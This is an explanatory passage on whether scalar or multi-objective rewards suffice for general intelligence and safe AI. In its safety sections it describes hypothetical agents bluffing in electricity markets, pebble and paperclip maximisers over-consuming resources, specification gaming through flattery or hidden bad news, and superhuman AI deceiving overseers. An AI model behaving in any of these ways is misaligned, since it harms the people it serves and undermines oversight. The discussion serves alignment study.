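This reward is a scalar, but it may depend on the entire past, which could be more than a real agent can store. A Markov reward exists if and only if a fifth axiom also holds, which says that any given step scales preferences about what follows by a fixed factor. The theorem concerns Richard Sutton's older idea that all goals amount to maximising a scalar reward, not the claim that intelligence arises from doing so. It is still relevant to the reply, because it means that whether one number can hold enough information depends on whether reasonable goals satisfy the axioms.

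Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), which applies the utility function to each run, a scalar reward given at the end of the run leads to the same best policy as a vector reward, provided the designer knows the utility function and the state records past results. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, cite a 2023 construction that makes this conversion. Vamplew and colleagues' claim that some utility functions need a vector reward is therefore too broad when applied to this case.

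### Averages and coin tosses

SER, which applies the utility function to averages, is different. The reservoir operator who cares about the worse-served town's average supply rates policies A and C equally but prefers a coin toss between them to either one. Under any scalar reward, with J as the expected total, the toss is worth

½ · J(A) + ½ · J(C)

This can't exceed the larger of J(A) and J(C), however much the agent remembers. The operator's preferences violate independence, which requires that replacing A with the equally good C half the time, or C with A, change nothing.

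Such preferences are common in this field. According to *AETDICE* (2026), SER utility functions typically favour balanced results. A scalar reward can still help to find the policies being mixed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, if utility always rises when an objective improves, a best policy for averages is a mixture of non-random policies, with no more of them than there are objectives. But in the reservoir, equal weights make A, C and the toss equally good, so choosing the toss requires something other than the scalar reward.

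Skalse and Abate proved more generally that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from linear weighting. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rankings by the worst-served objective, by the number of targets met or by strict priority. The result is the strongest formal support for the reply, but it has two conditions. The state must stay the same, so the designer can't add running totals to it, and the reward must rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a scalar is enough for any non-random policy that acts on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test by arguing that algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones they do find.

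A defender of scalar rewards can also ask why the operator cares about averages. If the towns have storage tanks, a run could last a year instead of a day. The state would record how much water each town had received, and the agent's reward, given on 31 December, would be the smaller total. The agent could then alternate between A and C without tossing a coin, and optimising ESR over one long run would achieve the same result as optimising SER over many short ones.

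This doesn't help when the chances themselves matter. A doctor with one dose and two equally sick patients may think a coin toss is fairer than choosing either patient, even though one of them gets nothing either way. The designer could reward tossing the coin, but the reward would then cover how the doctor decides as well as what the patients receive.

Mertens and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the reply, argue that some problems involve several timescales at once. In their simulation, an employer assigns three workers to tasks with toxic exposure. A large dose in one day, a high monthly total and a high long-run average can each do harm. Optimising for the monthly total produced a rotation that kept all three workers near the monthly limit, while optimising for the average protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced one. The comparison used only three random seeds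 and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may account for part of the difference. If the argument is right, it is also a problem for standard multi-objective methods, which apply utility at one timescale too.

### Strict priorities

Lexicographic ordering is Vamplew and colleagues' clearest example of a utility that no scalar can represent. Under this ordering, the second objective matters only when two options tie on the first. For example, a robot might put avoiding accidents first and earnings second.

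In a finite problem, a large penalty can do the same job. Suppose the available non-random policies differ in accident risk by at least one percentage point, unless they tie, and earn between 0 and 100. With a penalty of 10,001 per accident, an extra percentage point of risk costs 100.01, more than any possible gain in earnings. In general, the penalty W must satisfy

W > (largest difference in earnings) / (smallest non-zero difference in risk)

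In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) proved that a finite problem with lexicographic rewards and discounting always has a non-random best policy. Since there are finitely many non-random policies, a large enough penalty will make the best one score highest.

The penalty doesn't reproduce the full ranking, because the difference in risk between random policies can be arbitrarily small. With continuous outcomes, no real-valued function can reproduce the ranking. For each level x of the first objective, the outcomes (x, 0) and (x, 1) would need different scores, and the intervals between those scores couldn't overlap for different values of x. Each interval would then have to contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

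According to Shakerinava and colleagues, a second number becomes necessary when an outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than every safe option. This preference violates continuity, so utility needs two parts: the probability of avoiding the outcome and the expected utility if the agent avoids it. They accept that such preferences may be uncommon and that a scalar may suffice in a known, fixed environment.

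The reply's argument is stronger in unfamiliar environments, where the designer can't know the smallest difference in risk and so can't calculate a safe penalty. But strict priority would make the robot give up all its earnings to reduce an accident risk of one in a billion by a trillionth.

### When the price of fuel rises

Vamplew and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to argue that multi-policy learning is more flexible. If the car's engineers combine travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one reward and fuel then becomes much more expensive, they have to change the reward and retrain the car. With multi-policy learning, the car would already have policies for different fuel prices and could switch at once.

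In an invented example, a car can take a fast route that uses 30 minutes and 4 litres of fuel, or a slow one that uses 40 minutes and 2 litres. If a minute costs 0.30 and a litre costs 1, the fast route costs 13 and the slow one 14. If fuel doubles in price, they cost 17 and 16, so the car should switch to the slow route. A car that has stored only the totals 13 and 14 can't work this out, because they don't separate the cost of fuel from the cost of time.

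An agent trained with a scalar reward could adapt its route to changing fuel prices if it also received the price as an input. Engineers could train it at many prices, with a scalar reward each time, so that it learned how the best route depends on the price. Such an agent is called goal-conditioned because it takes a description of its current goal as an input. For Silver and colleagues, generalisation means coping with new states of a single complex world, and the price of fuel could be part of that state.

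Successor features are another option. The agent predicts the discounted sum of several features of its experience, here minutes and litres, and calculates values for any new set of weights:

value = w₁ · (expected minutes) + w₂ · (expected litres)

If costs are given negative weights, the car can compare the routes as soon as the price changes. Mertens and colleagues cite a proof that successor features are equivalent to multi-objective learning with linear utility. Ramos's doctoral advisers, Bazzan and da Silva, are among its authors. Successor features can't handle non-linear SER or ESR in general, but the fuel example doesn't need that.

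Both answers give the car more than a reward total. Successor features need separate signals for time and fuel, which is close to what Vamplew and colleagues want. Silver and colleagues can reply that these signals are observations, like the reading on a fuel gauge, and that their agent is allowed to learn from anything it observes. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call the signals rewards. Vector rewards also require designers to predict which quantities will matter. If a city introduced a charge for tyre dust, a car whose designers had recorded only time, comfort, safety and fuel would have to learn about tyre dust from scratch.

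### Which problem is the general one?

Vamplew and colleagues reject the idea that scalar reward is the general case. A scalar is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also works for scalars. They write that the reverse is not true, because turning a vector into a scalar loses information.

The first part is mathematically correct. The second generally holds under SER, but not under ESR when the designer knows the utility function. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2024 result that supports this, which is that SER can in theory express every ranking of policies that ESR can.

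Silver and colleagues used "general" differently, to mean one objective for every kind of environment instead of a separate formulation for each kind of problem. The point that a scalar is a vector of length one undermines their reason for setting multi-objective learning aside. It doesn't refute them, because a formalism can be less general than another and still be enough for intelligence.

Ordinary vector rewards also have limits. Skalse and Abate describe "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as always remaining able to return to the start. An engineer can write a scalar reward that fits such a task in any one known environment, but no single reward fits it in every environment, except in trivial cases. Adding more rewards of the same kind does not obviously help, since none of them would depend on what the agent could do. Later work by Vamplew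 and colleagues on utility functions for a single reward also suggests that much of the flexibility comes from keeping utility separate from reward rather than from the number of rewards.

### Many drives in one animal

The reply's other main argument comes from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals seek food, water, sex and company and try to avoid pain. Even the appetite for salt involves taste receptors, signals related to swallowing and digestion, and detectors that monitor the blood. People also have values such as fairness and loyalty, which Vamplew and colleagues think can't be reduced to one another.

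The most obvious candidate for a scalar reward in the brain is dopamine, a chemical messenger. Vamplew and colleagues argue that dopamine tracks reward prediction error, the gap between what an animal expected and what it got. In reinforcement learning, the usual formula is

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value the animal expected in its previous situation and V(s′) is the value of its new one. A fully expected reward produces no error. Vamplew and colleagues add that this one signal supports learning in many areas, including sight, hearing and smell, and that other chemicals such as oxytocin also matter.

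This doesn't count against a scalar reward, because scalar learners use prediction errors too. The update rule for Ramos's commuters shifts an estimate by α · (r − Q), which is the learning rate times the error. A single error signal could come from one reward or from several that the brain has already combined.

A region at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, may value different goods in a "common currency". Vamplew and colleagues reply that the exchange rates keep changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. But a scalar reward can depend on the state of the body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's work on homeostatic reinforcement learning takes this approach, rewarding an agent for bringing its body closer to a healthy state. In a simple version, the body's total need is

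D = (food shortage)² + (water shortage)²

and the reward is the amount by which D falls. If the food shortage is 4 and the water shortage is 1, eating one unit reduces the first term from 16 to 9 and earns 7, while drinking one unit earns 1. If the shortages are the other way round, so are the rewards. The exchange rate changes although the formula stays the same.

Silver and colleagues' hypothesis allows for this, because they count the body as part of the environment and use relief from hunger as the squirrel's reward. Changing exchange rates between food and water therefore rule out a fixed linear weighting of the two, but not a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. A scalar reward can reflect this too, since it can fall sharply after an injury and only slowly as food runs short.

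Separate systems that each learn from their own signal would be better evidence for the reply. Vamplew and colleagues cite a model by Steven Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal: one for the animal's overall success, one for local circuits such as those that control movement, and one that corrects specific errors. If the model is right, the brain doesn't learn from a single number. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to use extra signals for learning, so they could still treat the local signals as a means to the overall reward.

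Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence, and selection for it did produce intelligent animals with many drives. But selection acted on whole populations over many generations, and individual animals don't learn from how many descendants they have. Evolution is therefore weak evidence that a single learner with a simple reward could become as capable within its own lifetime.

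## Would agents with several objectives be safer?

Vamplew and colleagues argue against using a scalar reward to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, even if the method could work. They think an agent that maximises a single number is too likely to behave unsafely or unethically, and they want designers to make safety and ethics separate objectives in a vector reward. They also object that Silver and colleagues call for general intelligence without discussing its risks or suggesting a reward that would serve people well.

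### Pebbles and paperclips

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might quarry stone, invent machinery or found a company. They offer this as a sign of how much intelligence a simple reward can produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare the agent to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource in pursuit of its only goal, making paperclips.

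In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley propose adding objectives for safety, the law and social norms. They published the post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and Ramos was not a co-author. In a related post, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that with several objectives, each acts as a safeguard against the others.

An agent that maximises a utility function over several objectives is still a maximiser. Suppose the pebble collector's utility is the number of pebbles minus 1,000 for each injury. The agent will avoid hurting people, but it will strip a beach bare if nobody listed the beach as an objective. Diminishing returns help a little. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number of pebbles, the first 1,000 pebbles add about 6.9 and the next 1,000 only 0.7, so the agent has less reason to risk an injury for more of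 them. But damaging the beach still doesn't reduce its utility.

### Bluffing for cheaper electricity

Much less capable agents can also cause harm. Vamplew and colleagues describe software agents that store and trade locally generated electricity for households. Each agent tries to keep its household comfortable and its bills low, but it might learn to manipulate the market or submit bluff bids because these earn more reward. Vamplew and colleagues consider such behaviour unacceptable even if it maximises the agent's reward.

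A separate honesty objective would help only if somebody could detect and score bluffs. In that case, a fine within a scalar reward might also work, as tolls did for the selfish drivers in Ramos's simulations. The main advantage of keeping honesty separate is that a regulator could see how much bluffing each policy involves before approving one.

### Errors in the reward

Vamplew and colleagues point out that most problems that need general intelligence don't come with feedback as simple and immediate as a count of pebbles, so designers will often specify the reward wrongly. They expect fewer mistakes if designers can describe each objective separately. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this argument and cites two 2023 studies that found frequent errors in how people currently specify rewards.

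Each objective can still be wrong. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley suggest using several independently specified rewards to reduce the risk, but this works only if the rewards don't share a flaw. If two measures of a cleaning robot's work rely on the same camera, covering the lens makes both inaccurate.

Adding a safety objective can also create new problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that existing penalties for side effects could give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by others. A kitchen robot with such a penalty might stop the cook from cracking an egg. Krakovna and colleagues attribute some of these incentives to the choice of baseline (the state of the world that the penalty treats as undisturbed) and others to how the penalty measures departures from it.

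### Disagreement about ethics

Vamplew and colleagues write that a machine's ethics can only come from people, who disagree with each other. Philosophers are divided on basic moral questions, values differ between cultures and political parties, and priorities change over time, so nobody can be expected to specify the right reward at the first attempt. The engineers who build a self-driving car are also probably not ethicists or lawyers, so Vamplew and colleagues, like the guide, want other people to choose the car's trade-offs.

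A commenter on the forum post asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Vamplew answered that reinforcement learning may not be the best route to general intelligence, but that Silver and colleagues have the standing and resources to make it a likely one. He repeated the reply's main arguments against scalar rewards. He also suggested treating several ethical frameworks as separate objectives and having the agent look for the best compromise when they conflict.

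Finding a compromise requires a common scale. Suppose one framework scores two plans 10 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 6. The first plan has the higher total, but doubling the second framework's scores puts the second plan ahead, and neither framework determines which scale is right. The utility function therefore contains an ethical judgement of its own, although people can see it and argue about it.

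Another commenter shared the concern that "Reward is enough" pays too little attention to what actual reward signals are like. They wanted to go further than vector rewards and were working on designs for aligned AI that do not depend only on maximising reward.

### Review and adjust

Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle that lets people correct the agent's priorities after seeing the results:

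1. The agent learns a coverage set of policies.
2. An overseer selects a policy, possibly with feedback from users.
3. The agent carries out that policy.
4. The overseer reviews the outcome, along with the agent's explanation of why the policy was selected.
5. The overseer chooses another policy, changes the utility function or adds an objective.

Reviews can follow an accident or take place at regular intervals. As with the robot that broke the vase, the agent's explanation can help the overseer tell whether it made a wrong prediction or an unwanted trade-off. Choosing another policy fixes an unwanted trade-off at once, but adding a missing objective takes longer because the agent has to learn about it first.

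The cycle carries a risk because a set with a best policy for every possible utility function includes policies for users who care almost nothing about safety. An overseer who chose badly, or an intruder who gained access to the controls, could switch to one of these immediately. Designers could leave such policies out, but they would then have to decide in advance how much safety is enough.

Vamplew and colleagues also allow the overseer to be the AI itself or another AI. That would make frequent reviews practical, but an AI reviewing its own work might repeat the error that caused the problem.

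### A parrot in the factory

Some decisions can't wait for a review. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost output. They want the system to detect its uncertainty about the right trade-off and refer the decision to a responsible person. If it can't reach anyone, it should try to shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system may have to act at once and report its decision afterwards.

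In an invented version, stopping the line costs 10, and carrying on has a 50% chance of killing the parrot. The system thinks the factory's owners are equally likely to count the parrot's death as a cost of 5 or 50. Carrying on therefore has an expected cost of 2.5 or 25, depending on which figure is right, for an average of 13.75. Without asking, the system should stop the line, at a cost of 10. If it asks, it can carry on when the figure is 5 and stop when it is 50, so its expected cost is

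½ · 2.5 + ½ · 10 = 6.25

Asking is worthwhile if it lowers utility by less than 3.75. This reasoning depends on uncertainty about the utility function, not on the number of rewards, so an agent that was uncertain about its scalar reward could also defer to people. Separate objectives make it easier to tell the person which trade-off is in doubt. They wouldn't help if the designers had forgotten to include an objective for animals, because the agent would then have no trade-off involving animals to ask about.

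Vamplew and colleagues concede that human oversight may fail if an AI becomes superhuman, because it might have reasons to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or its reasoning might be too complex for people to understand. They still think oversight is worth attempting, and expect a multi-objective system to be more transparent than a single-objective one. However, a deceptive agent could misreport several numbers as easily as one, and they accept that their approach doesn't guarantee that people could manage a superhuman system.

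### Enough pebbles

Another way to restrain a maximiser is to give it a target that it can meet. Safety researchers call an agent that aims for enough, instead of as much as possible, a satisficing agent. In their 2024 paper on utility functions for a single reward, Vamplew and colleagues propose a utility that falls once the agent has collected enough:

u_ω = −|ω − total reward|

Here ω is the target. If ω is 100 pebbles, collecting exactly 100 scores 0, while collecting 70 or 130 scores −30. The agent therefore has no reason to cover the world in pebble quarries, and in a shared environment it would leave more for others. As with the mining company's reputation, users can compare policies for many values of ω before choosing one.

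The agent might still go to great lengths to hit the target exactly. Suppose that searching a beach yields 90 or 110 pebbles with equal probability, and building a factory yields exactly 100. Under ESR, which scores each run separately, the beach is worth −10 and the factory 0, so the agent builds the factory. Under SER, which scores the average yield, the beach also scores 0 because its average is 100, but so does an equal chance of 0 or 200 pebbles. Neither version accounts for any harm the agent does while collecting the first 100.

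### Tests on side effects

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues gave agents one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects (*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, 2021). They based the second reward on changes in the environment's state, so nobody has to list every possible harm. This partly answers the objection about omitted objectives, although a general measure of change can also penalise harmless or useful changes.

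Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, used four of these tasks to compare ways of combining the two rewards. Smith is also a co-author of the reply to Silver. The tasks take place on small grids:

- In two bottle tasks, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one if it carries two at a time. Dropped bottles break in one task but not in the other.
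- In the door task, it can take a short cut through doors and should close them behind it.
- In the box task, it must move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck.

A threshold method first keeps side effects within a set limit and then maximises the task reward. Soft maximin has no fixed limit but makes losses count for much more than gains. The version that did best overall transforms the value x of each objective before adding them up:

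f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 therefore counts as about 1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19. Smith and colleagues also tested a plain sum of the two rewards, which is equivalent to a scalar reward. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, tested it on 100 more, and repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average test results on a hidden score that measures what the designers really wanted.

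| Task | Threshold method | Soft maximin | Plain sum | Sum with side effects weighted 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | 40.0 | 4.4 | −4.0 | 40.0 |

The plain sum did clearly worse than the threshold method on three tasks, but only because it gave side effects too little weight. In the door task, leaving the doors open earns 45 for the task and loses 1 for the side effect, for a total of 44. Closing them takes two more moves and so earns 43. The agent leaves them open, although the hidden score for doing so is only 25. Any weight above 2 on the side effect reverses the choice. With a weight of 100, the sum did practically as well as the threshold method on every task.

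These experiments therefore don't show that safe behaviour requires a vector reward. But the right weight can be hard to guess, since a weight of 10 was enough for the doors but not for the box. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in their own work, single-objective agents were much harder to tune for safety than multi-objective ones on some problems.

The multi-objective methods also depended on scale. When Smith and colleagues reduced the side-effect reward to a hundredth of its original size, every method left the doors open. Soft maximin scored 4.4 on the box task, which is what an agent would average if it finished safely in 19 of 100 runs and pushed the box into the corner in the rest. On the other three tasks, though, soft maximin learned faster than the threshold method. With breakable bottles, the threshold agent sometimes stalled early in training because it rated every action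 that would finish the job as too risky.

In another test, agents had to keep up their supplies of food and drink, which were in different places. An agent using a plain sum collected only one, to avoid the penalty for moving between them, while agents using soft maximin and an older loss-averse method called MORE collected both. Smith and colleagues then added gold, which the agents didn't need to replenish. When gold was most valuable, the soft maximin agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the MORE agent, and ended up with slightly less food and drink. Whether that is better depends on how much risk the designer will accept for a gain.

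### Language models with several needs

Language models can receive several objectives as written feedback. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could balance such objectives over time.

In one task, the model had to keep a bodily need near a target. At each step, the level changed at random by between −5 and +3, and the model decided how much to add. Each unit it consumed earned 1 point, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. At 11 units too high, the penalty was 110, so consuming more would lose more points than it earned. Another version had two such needs. In a third task, the model had to divide up to 10 units per step between two growing stocks, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In a fourth, it had to harvest a resource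 without exhausting it.

The models received each reward separately, along with the full history of the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model on each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. Some runs went well throughout, but in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. It might then consume more and more, neglect one objective, or keep repeating its earlier actions regardless of the consequences.

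The models weren't trained on these rewards, so the results are only weak evidence about agents that learn from a vector reward. Both models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Still, the tests show that a model given separate objectives may not keep balancing them, even if it understands them.

### Rewards that users can adjust

According to the forum post, Sutton told Vamplew and his colleagues after their 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* leaves more room for people to change an agent's goals. It proposes rewards that combine measurable signals from the environment. As the agent learns, users report how satisfied they are, and their feedback changes which signals the reward uses and how it combines them. User feedback is thus the top-level goal, and the agent pursues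 the environmental signals to serve it.

This is much like the review-and-adjust cycle, since in both, people can correct the agent's priorities after seeing what it does. The main difference is that here the agent still maximises one combined reward and has to keep learning as that reward changes, whereas Vamplew and colleagues want an agent to have alternative policies ready.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that Silver and Sutton's plan won't work, starting from two known problems. In specification gaming, an agent earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour in new situations. Both can happen when the reward is user satisfaction. An agent could raise satisfaction by flattering people or hiding bad news, and users who didn't notice would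 give feedback that reinforced the deception. Making satisfaction one of several objectives would help only if another objective measured honesty without asking the same users.
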